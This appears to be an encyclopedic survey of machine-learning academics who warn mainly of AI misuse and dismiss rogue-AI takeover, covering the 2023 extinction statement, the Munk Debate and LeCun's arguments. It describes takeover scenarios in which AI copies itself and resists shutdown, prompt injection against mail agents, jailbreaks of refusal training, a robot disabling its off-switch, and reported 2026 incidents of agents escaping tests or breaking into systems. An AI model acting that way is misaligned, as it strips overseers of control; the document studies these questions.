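# Machine learning academics who warn of malicious AI use and reject rogue-AI scenarios, 2023 to 2026

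## The position, its terms and who holds it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. It underlies nearly everything now called artificial intelligence (AI). Its leading researchers disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Some fear that a capable enough system could escape human control. Others, including several of the best known, say that the danger comes from people who use AI to do harm, and that a machine takeover is fiction.

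The disagreement became a public dispute in 2023, after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It intensified again in September 2026, when two former safety researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that existential threats from AI were getting too little attention (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

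### Kinds of harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They sort harms by whether anyone intended them and whether the system did what its makers or users told it to do. Phishing, in which someone sends fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money, can illustrate the differences between these categories.

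**Misuse** is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a criminal could use the system to find a large company's employees on social media and write each of them a personal message that tricks them into revealing their password, then use the stolen passwords to break into the company. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example and point out that a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the steps, which the model has no information about.

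Suppose instead that the company's own security staff use AI to send employees practice phishing messages. A software fault loads the wrong address list, and thousands of customers get an alarming message about their accounts. This is an **accident** because nobody meant harm and the system did not work as designed.

**Misalignment** means an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user, with no ill-intentioned person behind it. It can happen even when the software runs perfectly. Suppose the staff tell the system to get as many employees as possible to click, and it writes to a man whose wife is in hospital that her test results are attached. The system has followed the instruction but defeated its purpose, because the instruction left out limits that any colleague would have taken for granted. Everyday cases can be as mild as a chatbot insulting its user. The dispute is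 over whether misalignment could ever become catastrophic.

**Rogue AI**, or takeover, is the scenario the sceptics reject. In it, an AI system starts sending phishing messages although it was given a different task, uses the stolen passwords to copy itself onto computers its operators don't know about, and keeps pursuing its own goals after they try to shut it down. In the extreme case, it seizes power or kills humanity.

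Journalists use "rogue" for events much less serious than takeover. Veiga defines a rogue agent as one that takes action beyond the task it was asked to perform, and AI companies disclosed several cases of this in the summer of 2026. A more exact name is **loss-of-control incident**, meaning a real event in which an AI system acted outside the limits its operators had set. People who agree on the facts of an incident still disagree about whether it has any bearing on takeover. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who fears takeover, debated the escape of an OpenAI system from its test environment that summer. Etzioni recounted in *Etzioni on AI* (2026) that they disagreed over whether it was rogue AI or human error.

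**Systemic risk** is harm that builds up without a single culprit or failure. For example, ten years of cheap machine-written fraud could leave people unable to believe any message from a bank, a hospital or a tax office, even if no one campaign was remarkable. Narayanan and Kapoor count the erosion of social trust, growing inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press as systemic risks. European law uses the term more broadly. The European Union's AI Act lists help with biological weapons and cyberattacks among its systemic risks, as well as models that copy themselves or escape human control, as Constantin noted in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). A European official who speaks of systemic risk may therefore mean misuse, rogue AI, or both.

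### Open-weight models and AI agents

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Many leading companies keep the file on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an **open-weight model** instead publishes the file and has no way to take it back. Anyone with suitable computers can run the model, study it and train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

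Meta began giving its models away in 2023, when Yann LeCun was its chief AI scientist. In that year's interview *Yann LeCun*, TIME asked him about a Stanford researcher's remark that this was like leaving a grenade in a grocery store for anyone to pick up. Open weights matter mostly to the argument about misuse, because a developer that releases them can no longer refuse a user.

An **AI agent** is a system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running code, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it finishes or gives up. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, Etzioni described getting tired of following ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions and asking the program whether it worked for him or he worked for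 it. Vercept, a start-up he co-founded, built an agent that could look at the user's screen, find the buttons and carry out the task directly.

Misuse of an AI agent can also look like rogue behavior. An agent that handles its owner's mail reads text from strangers, who can hide instructions in it, an attack called prompt injection. For example, the instructions might make the agent send phishing messages to everyone in the owner's address book. The owner is blameless and the agent has gone beyond its task, but this is still misuse because a person with bad intent planned it.

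### Two claims

The position holds that the main danger from AI is people who use it for harm, and that autonomous takeover is not a serious prospect. Speakers often treat these two claims as though either one followed from the other.

Someone can consider malicious AI use a serious danger without dismissing AI takeover, and can dismiss takeover without worrying much about misuse. A person who puts the chance of an AI-assisted plague this century at ten per cent and the chance of a takeover at two per cent can rank misuse first, but still has to treat takeover as a serious risk, since a two per cent chance of losing the world is serious by any ordinary standard. A person who thinks both chances are close to nil will dismiss takeover but has little reason to warn of misuse.

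Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research team, held roughly this position in December 2023. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, which he submitted to a United States Senate forum, listed three hypothetical catastrophes: an AI takeover that ends in extinction, cyberattacks that exploit security holes found by AI, and bioweapons made with AI's help. He doubted all of them. As an illustration, he put the first at one chance in ten million over a century. He expected better bug-finding to favour defenders, and thought a bioweapon would stay hard to make. He acknowledged one "realistic risk" in cybersecurity, that a state with advanced AI could attack a regional bank that lacks comparable AI. He also wanted regulation of particular applications, such as medical devices and lending software. His view of extinction has changed little since. In September 2026, as Constantin reported, he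 called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science".

LeCun, too, is surer of the second claim than of the first. He told TIME in 2023 that fears of mass disinformation, cyberattacks and lethal pathogens made with open models were like scenarios for a James Bond villain, though he granted that some people would misuse the technology. He has not softened his rejection of takeover scenarios. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Yet in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he said he had no doubt that machines would one day match human intelligence in every domain, and that people would still tell them what to work on.

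Narayanan and Kapoor make the second claim more cautiously. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They rank slow social harms above both misuse and takeover. Etzioni probably comes closest to holding the whole position. He told GeekWire that AI agents are powerful but "still tools", and warned that thousands of them could flood congressional, mayoral and school board races with coordinated fake media.

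### The people

The group consists of people who have a research record in machine learning or computer science and who made public statements on both claims between 2023 and 2026. They need not agree with both claims, and Ng is included although he does not. Politicians and executives who share the view are excluded because they lack the research record. One of them is the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who held OpenAI's management responsible when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Forlini presented his view alongside LeCun's.

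"Academic" describes these people loosely. Most hold or have held a university post, and several also have a financial stake in the industry whose risks they assess.

**Yann LeCun** shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the neural network technique behind current AI. He is a professor at New York University and, since leaving Meta, executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. The company is based on the premise that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not lead to human-level intelligence. He was raising $1 billion for it in June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. He acknowledged to TIME in 2023 that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent".

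**Andrew Ng**, an adjunct professor at Stanford, has wider business interests than anyone else in the group. His AI Fund, which builds new companies with entrepreneurs, has more than $370 million behind it. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Andrew Ng*, also lists him as founder of the training company DeepLearning.AI, executive chairman of LandingAI and chairman of Coursera. He gains if AI spreads quickly under light regulation. But his business interests are not all on one side of the debate. He sits on the board of Amazon, according to *Andrew Ng*, a profile from NACD, an American association of company directors. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the most prominent people giving the warnings that Ng dismisses.

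**Arvind Narayanan** is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where **Sayash Kapoor** did his doctoral research with him. They wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) together, which is their known stake in the debate. **Melanie Mitchell**, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines. She and LeCun argued against the proposition that AI research poses an existential threat in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023.

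**Oren Etzioni** ran the Allen Institute for AI from its start in 2013 until late 2022 and is professor emeritus at the University of Washington. The Conference Board's *Oren Etzioni* also lists him as founder of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that fights political deepfakes; technical director of a start-up incubator; and partner at the venture capital firm Madrona. He made money when Anthropic, which takes the opposite view to his on AI takeover, bought the start-up Vercept. He told GeekWire, in *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*, that he was pleased with the return but disappointed that Vercept was giving up so soon.

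**Fei-Fei Li**, a Stanford professor, led the project that built ImageNet, a dataset of labelled images that helped start the deep learning boom. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional space. She told the *Guardian* in 2023 that she was more concerned about present risks than distant ones, and she has said less about AI takeover than the others.

### Who stands outside the group

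LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both came to the opposite conclusion. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has since warned about both bad actors using AI and AI itself. UC San Diego's *Lecture12 existential risk* quotes him telling a television interviewer who asked how AI could kill people that a system much smarter than humans would be very good at manipulation, and that less intelligent things have seldom controlled more intelligent ones.

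Bengio, of the University of Montreal, also fears both malicious users and systems that nobody can stop. He submitted evidence to the Senate in the same month as Ng. Bengio (2023) stressed the pace of change in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, recalling that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. The two men therefore disagree with LeCun mainly about unstoppable systems, although LeCun also plays down much of the danger from malicious users.

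Some researchers have come to take rogue-AI scenarios more seriously. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

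Another group of critics, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and the linguist Emily Bender, also dismisses takeover scenarios but focuses on how companies and public bodies routinely use AI, rather than on criminals. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Others in this group study the low-paid workers who label training data. These harms can occur without anyone intending them, even when the software works as its owner wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise systemic risk, which in some ways puts them closer to these critics than to LeCun or Ng.

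## 2023: Replies to the warning of extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

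Many of the best-known signatories were academics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. It also pointed out that no leader from Meta had signed. IT Brew (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who worked at Meta, had not signed.

The sentence does not explain how AI might cause extinction. Its wording could describe a terrorist who designs a plague with a chatbot's help or a machine that escapes its makers' control. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, counted malicious use among the immediate risks and warned separately that future AIs could threaten human existence. The academics who replied over the following months mostly asked how extinction was supposed to happen.

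### First replies

Andrew Ng replied about a week later in The Batch, his training company's newsletter. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The harms he did recognise were bias, unfairness, inaccurate output, lost jobs and concentration of power. All of these can occur without malicious use, so his first reply was hardly a warning about misuse.

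Ng cited several people who shared his doubts, including the computer scientist Chris Manning, who described a large, quiet majority in the field that builds useful software and considers the risks manageable. Ng also repeated the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that each new technology sets off a moral panic. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever, and called the car "the devil wagon". Past false alarms are a reason to be skeptical of the next one, but they don't prove it false. Ng noted that prominent scientists shared the fear this time. Out of respect for some of them, he promised to ask people who believed in the risk how it could come about, and to report back.

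Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI since the 1980s, said some of the people writing open letters about AI were "just seeking attention", in an interview that the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk recorded on 15 June. He worried much more about nuclear weapons, which he described as a 60-year-old technology that could end civilisation in two hours without any AI. He expected commercial pressure to favour AI that is good for people.

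Yet Schmidhuber also said there was "no proof that we will be safe forever", and he regards humanity as a possible stepping stone to machine life that may take little interest in humans. He thinks the alarm is overdone but does not share LeCun's confidence that people will stay in charge.

### The Munk Debate

The two camps debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" on 22 June 2023 before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand about the arguments they planned to make, and The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet, published the interviews.

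LeCun mainly argued that making AI safe is an engineering problem like any other. Nobody had yet invented the design for human-level AI, he said, so asking how to make it safe was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. People would have to build such a system on purpose, starting with versions much less intelligent than humans that they could switch off. If they could not make it safe, they would not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars. He also argued that machines would have no drive to dominate and that good people would have more powerful AI than bad people, and he developed both arguments over the next year.

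The turbojet comparison applies to AI only if people can survive the early failures. A jet engine that fails kills at most the people on and under one aircraft, and engineers can study the wreck before they build the next one. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues object in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that if a superintelligence (an AI far beyond people in almost every mental skill) threatens humanity, there will probably be only one chance to respond correctly. Most of them are philosophers, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads.

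LeCun conceded that the language models behind ChatGPT would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaled up to human level, which he thought impossible. He had a safer design in mind but had not built it, and admitted that he did not know if it would work. He also bet that such models would disappear within five years. The bet runs until mid-2028, and ChatGPT and Claude still depend on them.

Mitchell concentrated on exaggerated accounts of what AI could already do. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. Mitchell looked into the episode and found that the model had no access to the web, and that the person running the test had suggested hiring someone and typed everything in. Her correction was useful, but it applied only to that test, and today's AI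 agents need no such help.

Griffiths asked Mitchell which of her opponents' scenarios she found most credible. Mitchell chose the misuse of AI by a bad actor, which she called "the only plausible one", over rogue AI. But she did not believe that AI would give anyone a powerful new way to destroy humanity, because an attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. She expected AI to magnify disinformation and bias, and perhaps to disrupt economies.

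Her opponents did not treat misuse and takeover as rivals. Tegmark described three ways in which AI could wipe people out:

- A rogue system relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't match human goals. When people cut down rainforest for money they drove species to extinction as a by-product, without any hostility towards them.
- A person who wants to kill as many people as possible, as some mass shooters do, gives that order to a superintelligent system that obeys perfectly.
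- Companies, armies and governments that keep humans in charge lose out to those that let AI decide, until people are neither needed nor in control.

The last of these does not require a criminal or a disobedient machine. When Griffiths put a version of it to Mitchell, she answered that AI would not soon become capable or autonomous enough to replace people in every part of life.

Bengio first said that once many people can use AI that is smarter than humans, someone, out of malice or misunderstanding, will almost certainly give it instructions that lead to a catastrophe. He then explained how a system could become dangerous without malice. Surviving helps a system reach almost any goal, so a system with a goal has a reason to protect itself. This gives it a reason to control its surroundings, including people, and perhaps to deceive them. He did not know whether such systems were three years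 away or thirty, and thought the work should start either way.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. Sources differ on the vote afterwards. Von Wendt (2023), who sided with Bengio and Tegmark and admitted to heavy bias, writes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system apparently broke down and the organisers collected votes by email. The post gives a result of 61 to 39, taken from the video, but a comment under it gives 64 to 36, from a tally the organisers posted later. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that LeCun and Mitchell won with a swing of three percentage points. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, written the following week, reports a gain of four points, a difference that rounding may explain.

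LeCun and Mitchell won on the organisers' count, but the count is poor evidence that they persuaded people. It is unknown how many people answered the email, and they may not have been typical of the audience. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure was the net swing. If 10 per cent had moved one way and 7 per cent the other, the net swing would also have been 3 points, although 17 per cent had changed their opinions. More than 60 per cent still backed the motion in every version of the result.

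Von Wendt at first reported that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio corrected this in the comments, saying that the estimate was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

### The essay in *Noema*

The most detailed reply was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, which appeared in the magazine *Noema* on 18 July. It examined the ways a superintelligence might exterminate people. All four disagreed with a senior figure at their own workplace. Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar belong to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, whose AI chief, Demis Hassabis, had signed the statement.

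They first attacked the idea that intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably brighter than plants. When one species does exterminate another, it competes for the same resources, hunts the other down or changes the environment. The four found that AI was doing none of these:

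- **Resources.** People supply AI with its electricity, chips and networks. A superintelligence would want to keep them alive, at least until mining, shipping, chip-making and construction could all run without human labour.
- **Hunting.** AI could kill on a large scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build autonomous weapons of that kind.
- **Environment.** The carbon emissions of AI were tiny beside those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

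The authors called these steps checkpoints, because at each one people would see the danger growing and could intervene.

The essay's biology refutes a bad argument for extinction but not the better argument that one species can wipe out others by changing their environment. In Tegmark's rainforest example, the species that did the damage was pursuing something else. Dependence also protects people less than the essay suggests, since a farmer who depends on cattle will keep them alive but give them no say in how the farm is run.

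Richards and colleagues anticipated the objection that a superintelligence could talk people into building whatever it needed. They proposed treating this like phishing, with training and software that help people resist manipulation, since human scammers already use AI to manipulate people. Swoboda and colleagues think this kind of reasoning underestimates a superintelligence, which could make money on financial markets, break into military networks through undiscovered software flaws and keep copies of itself in many places, so it would not have to wait for anyone to give it weapons. These abilities follow from the definition of superintelligence and are not evidence that anyone will build one.

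Swoboda and colleagues put more trust in the decision whether to build a superintelligence, though they doubt that people would recognise when they faced that decision or agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023.

In the rest of the *Noema* essay, the four gave priority to the harms of mass surveillance, economic disruption, concentrated wealth and power, biased models, badly designed systems in critical roles and, "perhaps foremost", people using AI to manipulate other people. They accepted that misuse of AI well short of superintelligence could kill on a massive scale. They called extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely but "not an impossibility", and supported some research on it. Of the 2023 replies, theirs is closest to the position that misuse is the serious danger and takeover is not.

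Some academics objected to the warning's phrase "global priority". They argued that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers have limited time, so focusing on extinction would take attention away from harms already happening. They also argued that a ban on publishing models might help prevent an AI from spreading beyond human control, but could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

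Later evidence has weakened part of this argument. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, that showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants worried much more about present harms than about existential risks, and reading about catastrophe did not distract them from present harms. But the experiments measured only the public's worries, while Richards and colleagues were also concerned with legislators' time and research money, where a trade-off is more likely.

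The four ended by hoping that work on the probable harms might also prevent the improbable one. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the stronger view that AI can destroy humanity only through human failings such as malice or carelessness, so correcting those failings makes it unnecessary to study takeover. They reply that someone has to study takeover to find out which failings matter. And if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the claim is true by definition and gives no guidance.

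### Ng reports back

Ng published his findings in the Halloween issue of The Batch (2023), dated 25 October, under the title *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. The people he consulted had worried about a bad actor using AI to make a bioweapon, and about AI inadvertently driving humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. He found both scenarios "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". In his view, they amounted to saying that it could happen, which he could not disprove, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't bring space aliens to wipe us out.

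The bioweapon is a case of misuse, and Ng dismissed it on the same ground as extinction by AI itself.

Ng thought the fear of extinction was doing damage. Some high school students taking courses from Kira Learning had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might end humanity. This is weak evidence, since Ng gave no numbers and Kira Learning is in the portfolio of his own AI Fund. He also feared that governments would require licences for large models, which would hold back open-source developers.

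He also suggested that some people who spread fear profit from it through speaking fees, donations and campaign contributions. He expanded on this in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter sent to subscribers on 30 October 2024 in The Batch (2024). He described companies that want rules to burden their competitors, founders who impress investors by calling their product dangerous, and people who make a mild warning, enjoy the praise and then feel bound to stay consistent. He conceded that nobody can easily tell what motivates a particular person, and that arguments about substance should count for most.

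That concession is right, and it greatly weakens the letter's argument. Signatories of the 2023 statement included philosophers, climate scientists and others with no AI product to sell. Ng and LeCun had commercial interests too. Richards and colleagues thought most researchers who raised the alarm were sincere.

### What a missing pathway proves

Ng argues in his complaint that those who warn of extinction should explain how it would happen, and that if they can't, others may disregard the warning. On MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster made the same complaint about the Munk Debate, saying that Tegmark had offered no credible mechanism.

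If nobody can list the steps by which AI would cause extinction, nobody can calculate a reliable probability that it will. Engineers also can't build defences against an attack they can't describe, which is why Richards and colleagues saw little practical use in guessing at a superintelligence's methods of manipulation. The missing mechanism also weakens the comparison in the 2023 statement, because people know how pandemics spread and what nuclear weapons do.

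But that doesn't show the danger is negligible. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the winning moves, but can be almost certain of losing because the grandmaster is much better and wants to win. In the case of AI, both conditions are in dispute. People who warn of takeover can reasonably leave out the exact steps, but they need to give evidence that AI will become much more capable than people and that its aims will conflict with theirs. Bengio's argument about self-preservation addresses the question of aims, but in 2023 it was mostly theoretical.

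The comparison with space aliens is unfair for a similar reason. Several companies openly intend to build AI that surpasses people, but nobody is working to bring aliens to Earth.

Ng's charge of vagueness also applies less well to misuse than to takeover. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system for designing medicines generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. An attacker would still have to make and spread the substance, but the known part of the pathway is enough to show where defences could go. Someone who takes misuse seriously on such evidence doesn't require a complete pathway, so they can't dismiss takeover merely because its pathway is incomplete.

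LeCun's promise of safety also has a gap, because his safe design did not exist when he said he was not worried. Bengio has since moved in a similar direction. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio's new research has made him more optimistic by "a big margin".

Who should carry the burden of proof depends on what is being decided. Tegmark pointed out that drug companies must persuade regulators that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and he wanted AI companies to do the same. Ng put the burden on those who would require licences, much as a court puts it on the prosecution. The choice between these rules depends on which mistake would be worse, so a small research budget needs much less justification than a ban.

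Two days after the debate, Bengio argued in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves attention when the harm could be so large. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, states the same principle in its title. Richards and colleagues compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, it outranks every other problem at any probability above zero.

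Their objection works against arguments that rely on infinite losses, but Bengio's argument doesn't need them. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. According to von Wendt, LeCun likened the chance of extinction by AI to that of extinction by an asteroid, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. With a world population of eight billion, that means 80 expected deaths. Tegmark's own estimate for AI was above 10 per cent, or more than 800 million expected deaths. The risk would hardly justify public spending at LeCun's figure, but at Tegmark's it would take priority over almost everything else in a national budget.

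## 2023 to 2024: Yann LeCun's argument that good AI will defeat bad AI

At the Munk Debate, LeCun claimed that machines would have no drive to dominate and that good people would have more powerful AI than bad people. He defended both claims at length, while still at Meta, in interviews with TIME on 26 January 2024 and with the podcaster Lex Fridman that March (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

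His case against a takeover has four premises:

1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.
2. People set an AI system's goals, and they have every reason to make it obedient.
3. Language models can't reach human-level intelligence, because they can't plan and don't understand the physical world.
4. AI will improve gradually, so people can correct its faults on the way.

LeCun also has a fallback. If somebody builds a dangerous system anyway, through malice or bad design, other people's AI will defeat it.

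### Why LeCun expects no takeover

LeCun has argued since at least 2019 that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct. He attributes the drive to dominate to social species such as humans, chimpanzees and wolves. He told Fridman that orangutans are almost as smart as people, but are not social and lack this drive. When he gave TIME the same example, the interviewer replied that this was why humans are the dominant species and orangutans are not. Orangutans do show that an intelligent animal can lack the drive to dominate, but they don't show what an intelligent machine would do in pursuit of some other goal.

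LeCun has a low opinion of language models because of how they work. A model estimates how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. LeCun compared this to a distracted person answering an easy question without thinking. He also calculated that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 50 times as much data as the largest models. Those models had trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. LeCun concluded that most knowledge comes from experience of the world and that text can't replace it.

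The calculation counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much anyone learns. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what it saw a moment earlier, and children born blind grow up to reason and plan as well as other people. The claim that language models can't reason or plan is also out of date, since they now write large programs and prove new theorems. In June 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, LeCun conceded that the models were smart in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and could invent new things there "a little bit". He still held that they cope badly with the physical world and that human-level intelligence was more than two or three years away.

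LeCun repeated to Fridman that human-level AI would come in stages rather than as an "event". He expected the process to take at least a decade, starting with something about as smart as a cat or a parrot, and called it ridiculous to think that one slightly faulty safeguard would kill everyone. He also extended his turbojet comparison from the Munk Debate, saying that jet-engine makers have no separate safety specialists because a better engine is a safer one, and that AI needs none either. The comparison leaves out aviation regulators, who must certify an engine before airliners can use it to carry passengers.

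His premise about goals does not apply to today's systems. He agreed with his critics that language models are "not controllable", because companies train them to refuse dangerous requests but users keep finding prompts that get around the training. He proposed replacing them with **objective-driven AI**, which would use a world model to predict the results of its actions. The system would search for a series of actions predicted to meet its objective, and would reject any series that breaks a guardrail, such as a rule against hurting people. The guardrails would apply every time the system chose an action, so no prompt could bypass them.

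At the United Nations, LeCun added the condition that the world model must be accurate. A system that wrongly predicts that a chemical is harmless could release it without breaking its rule against hurting people.

He also repeated his concession from the Munk Debate that language models would be unsafe at human level. His confidence therefore depends on a forecast about which kind of AI will reach that level first. If language models become dangerous before objective-driven AI works, he cannot claim that people control the models' goals.

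### Power as a means to other goals

Bengio gave the standard reply to LeCun at the Munk Debate, arguing that an AI system could seek power without any wish to dominate, because power and survival are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this idea **instrumental convergence**. Stuart Russell made the same argument to LeCun in a 2019 online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

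Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is *p*, the robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* by leaving the button alone and 1 by pressing it. Pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or any dislike of people.

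LeCun replied that only very stupid designers would leave the objective like that, just as only stupid engineers would build cars without brakes. In Russell's example, they could subtract a penalty for pressing the button, and the robot would leave it alone as long as the penalty was larger than *p*. LeCun had other answers too:

- The robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
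- Engineers can add new terms to the objective when they discover bad behaviour.
- Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack.
- A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources.

The penalty works because the example has only one button. A robot in a real kitchen could also lock the door or mislead the person, and the designers would have to foresee each trick or find a rule that covers them all. Zador, who was on LeCun's side, inadvertently showed how hard this is when he suggested that an all-powerful robot need not kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Unlike a robot fetching coffee, a system that runs a power grid never finishes its task, so it would always have a reason to survive.

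LeCun and Russell also disagreed about Facebook, where LeCun worked. Facebook had once chosen what to show people by maximising clicks. LeCun said it had dropped that objective years earlier, and he argued that this showed people can correct a bad objective. Russell thought the episode showed that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both readings are reasonable, and theMain question is whether people could still correct the objective if the system were much more capable than they are and had a reason to resist.

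Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not because of the stakes. LeCun accepted that good objectives are hard to design but thought an existential threat would have to be "explicitly designed as such".

### Good AI as a police force

In 2024, TIME asked LeCun what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate gave that goal to an AI. "Then, again, it's my good AI against your bad AI," he said. He argued that smarter, good AIs would take down the bad one, whether its maker had intended harm or merely designed it badly, and compared them to a society's police and armies.

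The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that no such monopoly would exist with open-source AI. LeCun replied that anyone in the United States can buy a gun, although the police there mostly have a legal monopoly on force. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

LeCun's reply concedes the interviewer's point, because American police fail to prevent the tens of thousands of gun deaths that occur each year. They mostly arrive after a shooting, and the country survives because one gunman can kill only so many people. Policing of this kind can contain AI misuse if each attack does limited damage, but not if one attack kills millions before anyone responds.

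LeCun expects good AI to win partly because he thinks most people are good. He told TIME that releasing AI widely speeds up progress so that "the bad guys always trail behind". He also expects inventions to spread too fast for anyone to keep a long lead, and told Fridman that other researchers reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, within three months. He argues that if Vladimir Putin built an AI to sway American voters, it would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would block the message like a spam filter.

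He also doubted that AI would help attackers much. He cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, as showing that the models of the time made it no easier to plan a biological attack. He told Fridman that instructions are not enough to build a weapon, and that even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen engines before one worked. But he told TIME that future systems were "a different story", so RAND's result is little help in judging the much smarter AI that his argument is about.

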